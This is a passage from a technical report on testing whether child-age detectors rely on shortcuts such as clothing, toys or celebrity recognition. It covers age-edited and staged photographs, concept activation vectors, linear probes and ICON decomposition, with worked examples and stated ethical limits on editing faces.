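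Human raters can catch shared errors if they judge the right thing. In the LANCE study, 15 people rated a sample of 50 edited pictures, and their comments showed that the editor had sometimes changed a person's gender or race along with the occupation. Prabhu and colleagues then checked all 781 pictures by hand and removed eight more. For a child detector, raters should estimate ages from crops, and the tester should drop any pair whose average estimates differ by more than those for two control copies. The tester should also report how many pairs were dropped from each group, because the remaining faces may be unusually easy.

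Taking real photographs in different settings avoids the need to edit images. A photographer can take the same volunteer's picture in a playroom and an office, with the same camera, pose and lamps. Small differences between shots will remain, and NIST's test with daily self-portraits showed that such differences matter. The photographer therefore needs several shots in each room, to compare the difference between rooms with the ordinary variation within one.

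Staging is slow and will rarely produce thousands of pictures, but a few dozen volunteers are enough for a rough check on the image editor. The tester photographs each volunteer in the office and the playroom, then uses the editor to turn the office picture into a playroom picture. If the detector changes its label for 4 per cent of the adults in real playrooms and 11 per cent in generated ones, much of the apparent shortcut probably comes from the editor.

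## Experiments that change the age and keep the surroundings

A detector that never flags anyone passes every test in which only the room changes. The tester therefore also needs two pictures in which the same person looks 16 in one and 22 in the other, with the same clothes, pose and background. A detector that relies on age should give them different scores. Editing the age is harder than editing the room, because the face has to change and the tester can't protect it by copying the original pixels back.

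### How an age editor works

Most age editors convert a face into a list of numbers, change the numbers, and convert them back into a picture. Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, used StyleGAN2, a generator that describes each face with 512 numbers. They found the numbers for 1,336 faces with age labels and fitted a linear formula that predicts age from them. The formula's coefficients give the direction in which the predicted age rises fastest, and an edit moves a face along it:

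new face = old face + s × age direction

A positive s makes the person look older and a negative s younger. The same step changes some faces by more years than others, so the researchers estimated ages at several values of s and fitted a separate curve for each age group.

Many newer editors use diffusion models and take the requested age as an input. *TimeMachine* (Mi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a numerical summary of the person's face from recognition software, along with the average summary of training faces at the requested age. Without the summary of the person's face, the editor still produced roughly the right age but no longer preserved the person's identity. The average age error rose only from 3.2 to 4.3 years, but the similarity between the edited and original faces fell from 0.68 to 0.09 (identical faces score 1).

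A tester therefore has to check identity, usually with face-recognition software, and the result depends on the software. Luevano and colleagues found that one program still recognised people after much larger age changes than another did. A high identity score may also mean that the editor changed very little. In *Face Time Traveller* (Kar, Ghadiya and colleagues, 2026), 35 people rated edited faces, and the editor rated best for identity had barely changed anyone's age. *AgeBooth* (2025) describes the same trade-off between preserving identity and changing age. In *The Aging Multiverse* (2025), two general-purpose editors kept people more recognisable than the paper's own method did, but made larger age errors.

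### The years around 18

Current editors can make an adult look decades older or younger while keeping the person recognisable, but they are much less dependable for target ages between 10 and 20. Mi and colleagues report errors of 1.9 years for edits to age 10 and 1.8 years for edits to age 20, but tested no age in between. Kar and colleagues' editor had an average error of 12.3 years for ages 10 to 14 and 7.1 years for ages 15 to 19, so a face meant to look 16 could easily look 23.

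The two papers report different errors even for the same software, an older diffusion editor called FADING. Its error was 2.3 years at age 10 in Mi's test and 13.7 years for ages 10 to 14 in Kar's. The tests used different photographs and age estimators, and either difference could explain the gap. A published error rate is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a new set of portraits.

Training data explains part of the weakness. Luevano and colleagues learned their age direction from faces that were half under 18 and half over 25, so the direction reflects the contrast between children and established adults. Kar and colleagues trained on photographs sorted into age groups and labelled each one with the middle age of its group, so a 15-year-old and a 19-year-old got the same label. Kireev and colleagues point out that such labels can't separate minors from adults in a test set. An editor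 trained on them can't learn the difference either.

### The age-response curve

A tester can produce an age-response curve by editing one portrait to show the person at a series of ages and plotting the detector's score against age. With perfect information, the score would drop from 1 to 0 on the person's eighteenth birthday. A photograph rarely contains enough evidence to distinguish 17 from 19, so the best realistic curve falls gradually and is steepest near 18.

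Suppose each person is photographed twice, once in a sweatshirt with a cartoon print and once in a suit jacket. The table compares a detector that relies on age, one that relies on clothing, and one that averages their scores. Each detector flags pictures that score above 0.5.

| Age shown | Age only, either outfit | Clothing only, sweatshirt | Clothing only, jacket | Mixed, sweatshirt | Mixed, jacket |
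|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 22 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The age detector's score is 1 / (1 + exp((age − 18) / 1.5)), which falls by about 0.17 a year at 18. The clothing detector's score doesn't change with age. The mixed detector's score falls half as fast as the age detector's, and it crosses the threshold at age 21.3 in the sweatshirt and 14.7 in the jacket. Changing clothes therefore has the same effect on its decision as a 6.6-year change in age.

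The difference between the two crossing points is better evidence of a shortcut than either point alone. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found that a model overestimated the ages of younger people and underestimated those of older people. On AgeDB, a collection of celebrity photographs, its average error ranged from 3.3 years too high to 4.8 years too low. An estimator that adds three years to a 15-year-old's age will cross the threshold at 15 in any outfit, which is a serious fault in a child detector but not evidence that it relies on clothes.

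Averaging can hide a good response to age. If half the people cross the threshold sharply at 15 and the other half at 21, the average curve is almost level at 18, although every individual curve is steep. The tester should report the spread of individual crossing points as well as the average.

A workable test might use head-and-shoulders portraits of 100 adult volunteers aged 18 to 30, each photographed in both outfits. Editing every portrait to seven ages from 14 to 26 would give 1,400 pictures. The horizontal axis should show the age that human raters estimate, because edits often miss the requested age. If the edits change apparent age by only half as much as requested, plotting results against the requested age will make even a perfect detector seem half as sensitive to age as it is.

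### The editor's idea of a child

An editor learns whatever distinguishes young faces from older ones in its training pictures, including hairstyles and expressions. *Synthetic Speaking Children* (2023) describes an extreme case, ChildGAN, a generator of children's faces trained on pictures of adults that other generators and phone apps had turned into children. It could learn only what those tools treated as childlike. A detector that had learned the same stereotype would respond strongly to such faces and pass the test, but it might miss a real sixteen-year-old.

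Some results are consistent with this problem but don't prove it. Falkenberg, Ottsen and colleagues (2023), in *Child Face Recognition at Scale*, edited synthetic adults into children and used recognition software to compare the faces of different people. The average similarity rose from 0.08 for adults to 0.12 at ages 13 to 16 and 0.20 at ages 1 to 4. The editing may have given everyone much the same child's face, but recognition software also has more trouble telling real children apart, so the software may be responsible for the rise.

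Falkenberg and colleagues can remove a known side effect from an age direction a by subtracting its overlap with another direction b, such as the direction for smiling:

corrected direction = a − (a · b) b

Suppose the smiling direction b has length 1 and its overlap with the age direction, a · b, is 0.3. The editor subtracts 0.3b from a, and moving along the corrected direction no longer moves the face along b. This works only for side effects that someone has thought of and can measure. The tester should also repeat the experiment with an editor trained on different photographs, and ask raters what else has changed besides age.

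### Young faces on adult bodies

Age editors usually change the face and leave the body alone. This works for testing a detector that uses only faces, but the results can be misleading if the detector also uses bodies. Creţu and colleagues used a version of MiVOLO that estimates an age from each face and each body and flags the picture if any estimate is under 18. If an editor makes a 30-year-old's face look 14, the face estimate alone triggers the flag, so the test doesn't measure how the detector uses bodies. If an editor makes a 16-year-old's face look 30, the body estimate could keep the picture flagged. The detector would then seem very sensitive to age in one direction and insensitive in the other.

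The remedy for a mismatch between an age-edited face and the body is to crop the portraits at the shoulders and keep the edited age within a few years of the person's real age, when face and build still roughly match. Generating a younger body is not acceptable. Testing how a detector uses height and proportions requires ordinary photographs of real people taken as they grew up.

### Checking an editor with an age estimator

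Researchers usually check an age edit by running an age estimator on it. This check can be circular if the editor was trained on the same estimator's labels, because the editor can learn the estimator's mistakes, which the check will then miss. Mi and colleagues used MiVOLO to label the roughly one million faces on which they trained their editor. The editor's average error is 3.1 years when measured with MiVOLO, but 4.1 to 8.8 years when measured with four other estimators on the same pictures. Testing a MiVOLO-based detector on these pictures would probably overstate the detector's accuracy.

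A second age estimator helps, but it has biases of its own. Kar and colleagues selected real photographs that one estimator had labelled as showing 60-year-olds, and another estimator put the average age at 65.

Human raters can check the edited ages without relying on an automated estimator, but they need to estimate each person's age in years without knowing the age requested from the editor. In a blind study by Mi and colleagues, 49 people compared the new editor's pictures with those of two older editors and preferred the new one for age accuracy about three-quarters of the time. Those preferences rank the editors but don't measure how old anyone looks. Mixing in real portraits of people with known ages lets the tester measure the raters' own bias, such as the tendency to overestimate young adults' ages. The estimator inside the detector under test should not be used to train the editor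 or choose the pictures.

### Lost skin detail

Converting a face into numbers and back can make it look younger even without an age edit. When Luevano and colleagues set s to zero, their age estimator gave the reconstructed faces lower ages than the real ones, likely because the generator loses fine lines and skin texture. In Kar's test, real photographs had an average blur score of 1.73, while edited ones scored between 2.18 and 3.42. Those edits made people look 60, so the figures for teenage targets may differ.

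The tester should therefore compare each edited face with a copy reconstructed at s = 0. Suppose a detector estimates 26 from the original portrait, 23 from the reconstruction and 19 from the edited version. Processing accounts for three years of the seven-year drop, and the edit accounts for the other four. Larger edits may remove more detail, so the tester should also blur some unedited portraits to match the edited ones and measure how much the blur alone changes the estimate.

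### The same people at different ages

Real photographs of the same person taken over many years avoid all four problems because they involve no editor. The best-known collection is FG-Net, which *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) describes as 1,002 images of 82 people who are not celebrities. It has about 12 pictures per person and covers ages 0 to 69. *Finding Missing Children* (2019) notes that it includes only a small number of children, so it can provide few pairs with one picture from before age 18 and one from after. Clothes, cameras and rooms also change over the years, so these photographs can't isolate the effect of age as an edit can, but they can be used to check whether an editor's results are realistic.

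Collections with better controls are hard to get. Falkenberg and colleagues list six sets of real children's faces, none of which was publicly available when they wrote. One of them, Young Face Aging, contains 2,293 photographs of 231 schoolchildren, taken up to three years apart with little variation in pose, expression or lighting, but it includes no one older than 14. *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data* (Hossain and Schuckers, 2026) used it to study how well face recognition software works as children grow.

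Kar and colleagues edited pictures of five celebrities to another age range and back again, and the results had an average similarity of 0.80 to the originals. When they compared edited faces with real photographs of the same celebrities at the target age, the average similarity was only 0.55. Differences in pose and lighting probably explain some of the gap. The comparison with real photographs matters because it would reveal an editor that changed nothing, which would score perfectly on the round trip.

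For the years around 18, a tester could ask adult volunteers for ordinary portraits of themselves as teenagers, with known dates. The tester then edits a current portrait of each volunteer to look 16 and compares the detector's scores for the edited portrait and the real one from age 16. If the edited faces average 0.85 and the real ones 0.60, the editing probably exaggerates youth, and the response curve will look steeper than it should.

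### Synthetic datasets and published tests

Because real pictures are scarce, researchers have built synthetic collections. For HDA-SynChildFaces, Falkenberg and colleagues generated adult faces, balanced them across six racial groups, and edited each one into five younger age groups. They then made 18 variations of every picture, changing the pose, expression, lighting or compression. The set covers 1,652 people in six age groups, with 19 versions of each face at each age, for a total of 188,328 images (printed in the paper as 188,832, with two digits swapped). They used it to test face recognition. At a setting that wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of strangers, one program failed to match 0.04 per cent of pairs showing the same adult and 2.49 per cent of pairs showing the same child aged 1 to 4.

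The set is less useful for testing child detectors. Its oldest child group is 13 to 16 and its adults are 20 or older, so it leaves out ages 17 to 19, which are the most difficult. Software also assigned the ages, so a high score partly measures agreement with that software. Luevano and colleagues released a larger set, with 20,000 synthetic people at ten ages each. They suggest using it to test age checks, but their paper reports no such test. *ChildDiffusion* (Farooq, Yao and Corcoran, 2024) generates children's faces from text prompts instead of editing images of adults.

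Novikov, Vranka and colleagues came closer to testing age estimators in *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025). They used 12,960 prompts to request portraits at 30 ages between 10 and 78 from three generators, then ran two estimators on the results. For requested ages of 10 to 19, one estimator's estimates differed from the requested age by an average of 1.9 years with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 4.8 years with Flux. The same estimator gave more consistent results on real photographs. With Flux, its estimates were also 2.2 years above the requested age for men and 0.7 years above it for women.

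These errors combine the generator's mistakes with the estimator's. If a generator draws a requested 15-year-old as a 19-year-old, an estimator that outputs 19 is correct about the picture but is scored as four years off. Each portrait also shows a different invented person, so the study can't hold clothing and identity fixed. Mi and colleagues had matched pictures and five estimators, but they used the estimators to judge the editor. None of these studies measured how a child detector's score changes with age while everything else stays the same.

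### Limits on making people look younger

In *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), Guest, Lievens and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to test systems that affect children's lives on images of children who don't exist. Synthetic faces reduce the need to collect pictures of real children, but Guest and colleagues warn that data-protection law may still apply, depending on how the images were made. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a dataset of synthetic people. It offers no formal privacy guarantee because its generator learned from real faces. Instead, its developers check that the generated faces aren't too close to real ones.

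The source pictures for an age-editing test should be ordinary clothed portraits, either fully synthetic or of consenting adults. The adults must consent to being edited to look like children, not just to being photographed. The experiment must never use pictures with any sexual context. British law covers pseudo-photographs of children, so making the person in such a picture look younger could produce illegal material.

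The tester should also not make anyone look younger than the question requires. For example, a test of the boundary at 18 doesn't need faces edited to look like toddlers. Edited faces of real volunteers should stay on a restricted system, and the tester can publish the response curves without them. If other researchers need the pictures to check the work, the tester can give approved groups access under an agreement that forbids further editing.

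## Testing which concepts a model uses internally

Editing experiments need only the detector's outputs. A developer with access to the network can also examine the numbers it computes between the picture and the score. These numbers, called activations, come in layers, each calculated from the one before. Concept tests look for a concept such as "toys" in one layer's activations and measure whether it affects the child score. They don't use edited pictures, so an image generator can't distort the result, but they can go wrong in other ways.

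### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether a child detector relies on toys, the tester collects pictures with toys and random pictures, runs both through the detector, and records the activations at one layer. If the layer has 512 activations, each picture becomes a point in 512-dimensional space. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the toy points from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the toy points. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures.

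The tester then takes pictures of children and calculates how the child score would change if their activations moved slightly in the toy direction. Let f(x) be the activations for picture x, h the rest of the network, which turns activations into a child score, and v the CAV, scaled to length 1:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here ∇h is the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises with each activation. S(x) is positive if a small step towards toys raises the child score. The TCAV score is the share of child pictures for which this happens:

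TCAV = (number of child pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of child pictures)

If S(x) is positive for 150 of 200 pictures of children, the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 1 means that toys consistently raise the detector's output for "child", a score near 0 means that they consistently lower it, and a score near 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect.

All 200 results use the same CAV, and even a meaningless direction can happen to agree with the gradient on most pictures. So 150 positive results could occur by chance, though they almost never would if the results were independent. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different set of random pictures each time, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

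The tester can also compare the toy scores with the scores of random directions. Suppose that 20 toy CAVs have an average score of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and 20 CAVs each trained to separate two random sets of pictures have an average score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference between the averages is about five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A single toy CAV with a score of 0.75 would be much weaker evidence, because about one in ten random directions would score at least that high if their scores are roughly normally distributed.

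The choice of layer also matters. If the child score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, the gradient at that layer is the same for every picture. All 200 pictures then give the same result, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

The TCAV score also ignores the size of the effect, as these invented results for 200 pictures of children show:

| Concept | Pictures with positive S | S when positive | S when negative | TCAV score | Average S |
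|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial proportions | 150 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.275 |
| Toys | 150 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.75 | 0.0005 |
| School uniforms | 60 | 2.00 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.593 |

Facial proportions and toys have the same TCAV score, although the average effect of facial proportions is 550 times larger. The score of 0.30 for uniforms suggests that they count against "child", but they have the largest average effect of the three because their effect is very large in 60 pictures. A tester should therefore report the average of S next to the TCAV score. This average can't replace the score effects measured with edited pairs, because it describes only a very small step in the activations, and adding a box of toys to a room may change them a lot.

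Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks that could use captions as a shortcut. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and for cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the captions they were trained on matched less often. Heatmaps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a decision, were far less useful. When 50 people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, they correctly identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

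TCAV also found a gender shortcut in a widely used image classifier. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the classifier's "apron" category, even though its training labels didn't include gender.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

The accuracy of the linear classifier behind a CAV indicates whether the layer contains information about toys. If the classifier separates toy pictures from random ones poorly, the layer has not sufficiently learned the concept, as *FastCAV* (2025) explains. A linear probe is the same kind of classifier used on its own, with its accuracy as the measure of importance. However, high accuracy shows only that the layer contains the information. TCAV is meant to show whether the detector also uses that information, by following the gradient to the output.

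A probe can detect a concept in a layer even when the detector doesn't use it. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, a, which rises with how young the face looks, and t, which rises with toys. If the child score is 2a, a probe can read toys perfectly from t, but moving along the true toy direction, (0, 1), doesn't change the score.

But the tester has to estimate that direction from pictures. Suppose the toy pictures mostly show children and their activations average (0.8, 1), while the random pictures average (0.2, 0). Subtracting the random average from the toy average, which is a simple way to compute a CAV, gives (0.6, 1). A step in this direction raises both a and t, so it raises the child score for every picture. The TCAV score is therefore 1, and the tester would conclude that the detector depends completely on toys, even though it ignores them.

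*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this mixing of concepts in a CAV entanglement. The remedy is to choose better pictures. Delzer and Bender write that the pictures used to compute a CAV for a shortcut should usually all come from the same class. For example, if pictures of children with toys average (0.8, 1) and pictures of children without toys average (0.8, 0), the difference is (0, 1), the correct direction.

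Sorting other pictures by how well their activations match the CAV can reveal entanglement. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEOs in the concept pictures wore suits. A tester could sort pictures of adults without toys by the toy CAV. If the youngest-looking adults rank highest, the CAV has picked up age.

*Explaining Explainability* describes two other problems that are harder to see by sorting. A CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the picture, so if toys are always on the floor, the CAV for toys may partly represent objects near the bottom edge. CAVs for the same concept can also be inconsistent between layers, so a result from one layer may not hold at the next.

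### How stable the scores are

The TCAV score varies between runs because each run uses different random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which would support opposite conclusions about the concept. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures, and their experiments with images, text, tables and vision-language models agreed: ten times as many random pictures gave about a tenth of the variance.

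But the TCAV score often didn't become more stable. It counts only whether S(x) is positive, and a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign when S(x) is close to zero. Suppose S(x) is always positive for 130 of the 200 child pictures, always negative for 30, and close to zero for 40. Those 40 all depend on the same CAV, so their signs may switch together and move the score between 0.65 and 0.85. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls as the number of runs increases.

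Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. In one version, each picture contributes

Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) caused by the choice of pictures for the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 0.04, a picture with S = 0.02 contributes 0.69 instead of 1, and one with S = −0.02 contributes 0.31 instead of 0. A picture with S = 0.12 contributes 0.999, almost a full vote. If S(x) is normally distributed around its true value and positive and negative effects were equally plausible beforehand, the contribution is the probability that the concept really raises the score for that picture.

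Schnoor and colleagues compared four versions of the TCAV score on photographs of birds, using ten attributes and ten classes and recomputing each CAV 250 times. The ordinary version was consistently the most variable. The new versions hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so their main benefit is to show how uncertain each result is.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the pictures for one CAV, while Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs. The two recommendations apply to different scores. With yes-or-no counts, averaging several runs is the better way to reduce the variance. With gradual counts, one CAV can give the same expected score as the averaged runs, with about a third less variance in the mathematical model that Schnoor and colleagues use. A tester who can estimate τ should probably choose the gradual version.

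Neither remedy helps if the CAV points in the wrong direction. Some attributes in the bird photographs were more common in certain species, and a CAV computed from all birds together often gave quite different results from one that weighted the species equally. A toy CAV computed mostly from pictures of children has the same fault. Adding more pictures of the same kind would make its results more stable without correcting them.

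Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that CAVs can also depend strongly on the fairly arbitrary choice of pictures without the concept, and that someone could deliberately manipulate the scores. A tester should therefore choose these reference pictures before seeing any results and describe them in the report. For toys, pictures of similar rooms without toys are a better reference than landscapes, because a CAV that separates toys from landscapes may partly represent being indoors.

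### Removing a shortcut with its CAV

If a CAV represents a shortcut correctly, a developer should be able to use it to stop the detector from relying on that shortcut. Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study of five correction methods included two that use CAVs this way. One deletes the part of the activations that lies along the CAV. The other retrains the network with a penalty on the square of S(x), so the score becomes less sensitive to the shortcut. The tests were deliberately hard, with few training pictures and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation data.

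The methods based on explanations of the model, including these two, generally did better than the conventional ones. The most consistently effective method generates counterfactual pictures, instead of using CAVs, and retrains the network on those in which only the shortcut changed. Bender also helped to develop that method, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

Four of the five methods need labels that show which pictures contain the shortcut. Labelling by hand is often infeasible, and the study's automatic tool performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. The study measured how well networks performed after correction, not whether TCAV scores were right, so it is only indirect evidence about concept tests.

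Deleting a direction can remove useful information, as can removing the scanning site from the Parkinson's classifier. In the example with two activations, deleting the faulty direction (0.6, 1) would remove some of the information about the face along with the toys.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that probes and CAVs produce false alarms because they examine one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, considers all the listed concepts together with the outcome (here, whether the picture shows a child) and calculates what share of the variation in a layer's activations each explains.

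The tester needs a few hundred pictures labelled for every concept and for the outcome. ICON first puts all the variables on the same scale. It then finds one weighted combination of activations and one of concepts that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts both from the data and repeats the search on what is left, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1 per cent to the association captured so far.

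For each combination of activations, ICON then divides the explained variance among the concepts. It adds them to a regression one at a time, starting with the concept that has the largest weight, and credits each one only with the variance that the earlier ones didn't explain. Added up over all the combinations, the shares satisfy

share of toys + share of uniforms + … + share of the child label + unexplained share = 1

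For example, suppose a combination of activations has a correlation of 0.8 with the child label and 0.6 with toys, and the child label and toys have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. A method that examined each concept separately would report that the child label explains 64 per cent of the combination's variance (0.8 squared) and toys explain 36 per cent (0.6 squared). But if the activations followed only the child label, we would still expect them to have a correlation of 0.6 with toys (0.8 × 0.75). ICON therefore assigns 64 per cent to the child label and nothing to toys.

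This rule reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real shortcut. When two concepts overlap, the rule assigns all the variance they share to the stronger one. If a detector relied on both faces and toys, the rule could therefore understate its reliance on toys.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on small artificial images for which they could calculate the correct answer. Of 100 concepts, only 15 affected the images, and many of the other 85 were correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and gave each method the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, which ranges from 0 to 1.

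| Layer | Error of ICON | Error of the best of seven alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON was clearly better at the hidden layers and about as good as the best alternative at the output. An error of 0.22 still means that it assigned 22 per cent of the total importance to the wrong concepts. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours ICON over probes and CAVs, because the correct answer is a share of variance, which ICON estimates directly, while probe and CAV scores measure something else.

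Another result from the same experiment doesn't depend on that choice of scale. As the correlation between irrelevant concepts and relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12. With ICON, it grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

### A skin-cancer model that never saw the artefact

The experiment most relevant to child detectors used photographs of skin conditions. Rane and colleagues removed every picture that contained a microscope lens and trained a clean model on the rest. They then trained nine more models on sets in which they had inserted a lens into 10 to 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures. As this planted shortcut became more common, the importance ICON measured for the lens at the model's output rose from about zero to 43 per cent.

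Rane and colleagues then tested the clean model on pictures in which the lens was correlated with melanoma, at levels from 0.30 to 0.94. The training pictures had not included the lens, so they took its correct importance in the model's last two layers to be zero. ICON gave the lens less than 1 per cent importance every time. A linear probe's estimate rose with the correlation, reaching 12 per cent, and two CAV methods also gave the lens substantial importance.

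The probe went wrong because the clean model responds to melanoma, which predicts the lens in these test pictures. Similarly, the activations of a detector that uses only faces would predict toys in any test set where most of the children have toys. The correct importance may not be exactly zero, because an unfamiliar object can disturb a network that never learned to use it. But that wouldn't explain why the probe's importance estimate rose with the correlation.

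Rane and colleagues also examined a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the variation in the network's output to true age and less than 1 per cent to a few other concepts combined. A linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, probably because retired people are older. For the top concepts from both methods, the team tested statistically whether the output still depended on each one once age and the other concepts were known. They found small dependencies only for the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, which did not include employment status.

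### What the unexplained share means

In the brain-age network, about 22 per cent of the variation in the output remained unexplained. Rane and colleagues also give this figure for two skin-cancer models, where it was much higher, at about 80 per cent or more in every hidden layer and about 55 per cent at the output of the clean model. The percentages for the lens exclude the unexplained variation. If a concept has 10 per cent of the explained importance in a layer where 80 per cent of the variation is unexplained, it accounts for only 2 per cent of the layer's variation.

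A large unexplained share can mean that the model has learned something missing from the tester's list, such as camera angle, or that the layer represents a listed concept in a way that no straight direction can capture. For example, an activation might be high for both very few and very many toys. ICON can't distinguish these explanations, so a large share is a reason to add concepts and test again, but it isn't evidence of a hidden shortcut.

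Much of the variation in a hidden layer may not affect the decision. In the artificial images, visible details that were irrelevant to the outcome accounted for 72 to 84 per cent of the true importance at the second-to-last hidden layer, but only 1 to 2 per cent at the output. A tester should therefore follow each concept through the layers. In the skin-cancer experiment, the lens appeared in the early layers of both the clean model and the model with the planted shortcut, but it persisted to the output only in the model with the shortcut. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with a separate test, because ICON involves only observing the model, without changing anything.

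### A concept set for a child detector

A test of a child detector, again using ordinary photographs of clothed people, should include contextual cues, bodily cues and the facial evidence the detector is supposed to use.

| Concept | Pictures with the concept | Pictures without it | Acceptable evidence of age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | Children with toys | Children in similar rooms without toys | No |
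| School uniforms | Children in uniform | The same children in other clothes | No |
| Playgrounds | Children on playgrounds | Children in parks without play equipment | No |
| Small bodies | Short adults beside a door | Tall adults beside the same door | Only in part |
| Facial proportions | Cropped faces of younger teenagers | Cropped faces of adults | Yes |

Facial proportions are a check on the method. If the test finds that they have no effect in a detector that sees only faces, something is wrong with the concept pictures or the chosen layer. The tester should also compute a second CAV for toys, using pictures of adults with and without toys. If it points in nearly the same direction as the one from children, the direction probably represents toys and not age.

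The tester should take particular care with the concepts of toys and small bodies, because pictures of toddlers often show both. The tester can calculate the cosine between the two concept activation vectors (CAVs), which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. If the cosine is high, such as 0.8, high TCAV scores for both concepts may reflect a single effect, and the tester should look for more pictures of toddlers without toys and older children with toys.

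About 500 pictures labelled for all five concepts and for the person's age group would be a reasonable start for ICON, since its error on the artificial images levelled off at about 250 pictures. The set needs enough children without toys and adults with toys to separate age from toys. Labels for indoor scenes, camera angle and the number of people would probably reduce the unexplained share.

The developer can check the whole procedure by planting a shortcut in the training data. They train one copy of the detector on pictures in which most of the children appear inside a coloured border, and another copy on the same pictures without borders. The test should show that the first copy uses the border and the second does not, even when the test pictures have borders mainly around children.

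These methods all require the network's activations, so outsiders can't run them on a commercial service such as Rekognition. They can run them on open vision-language models, and Wenkmann and Garreau have already computed CAVs in a version of LLaVA. For a model that answers in words, the difference between its internal scores for "yes" and "no" can serve as the child score.

No published test of a child detector appears to use CAVs, linear probes or ICON, although companies may have run such tests privately. The closest published work is on age estimation, where *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* changes the activations of vision-language models to steer them away from a shortcut.

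## Vision-language models that recognise the person instead of judging age

A vision-language model that recognises an actor in a photograph can recall roughly how old he is and report that number without judging his face. Imgrund and colleagues named this the identity shortcut in their May 2026 paper, *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*. The shortcut can give the wrong age even when the model identifies the right person, because the photograph may be old. A photograph of a former child star at age 12 might get an estimate of 45, and a detector of minors would miss him. The shortcut also fails when the model mistakes a stranger for someone famous.

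### A second model as the control

The ideal experiment would show the same picture to two copies of a VLM that differ only in whether they can recognise the person in it. This is impractical because retraining a VLM without data on that person costs too much, and current methods of removing information from a trained model also damage its other abilities.

Imgrund and colleagues therefore used MiVOLO, which estimates age from the face and body, as a stand-in for a VLM that does not recognise the person. To find out whom each VLM recognised in AgeDB, which includes names, they asked it to name the person and accepted answers at most four single-letter edits from the correct name. This allows for accents and variant spellings, but would also accept "Sean Bean" for Sean Penn. CelebA is larger but has no names, so they asked the same VLM in a separate conversation whether its answer was right,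 which means it could confirm its own mistake.

They then compared the VLM with MiVOLO on recognised faces and on random ones:

estimated effect = D(recognised faces) − D(random faces)

Here D is the average difference, in years, between the VLM's results and MiVOLO's. These results differ for many reasons besides fame, such as the models' training data, and subtracting the second term is meant to remove those other differences. The estimated effect was 1.16 years for Gemma 3, 1.45 years for Gemini 3 Flash and about zero for Qwen 3.5.

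The method assumes that MiVOLO doesn't recognise celebrities itself. This is plausible because human annotators supplied the ages in its main training set, rather than biographies. However, *Beyond Specialization* (Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and Tolstykh, 2024) reports that the training set of a later version was enlarged by about 40 per cent, partly with pictures from LAION-5B, a huge web collection that probably includes famous people.

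Better support comes from Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, who tested whether the internal features of 14 models could show that two photographs were of the same person. The age estimators fell far short of the accuracy that identity checks require. They still did poorly on the harder tests after Marshalkin trained an extra component to extract identity from their features. (Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which makes one of the age estimators in the study.)

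### Why the result for Qwen misleads

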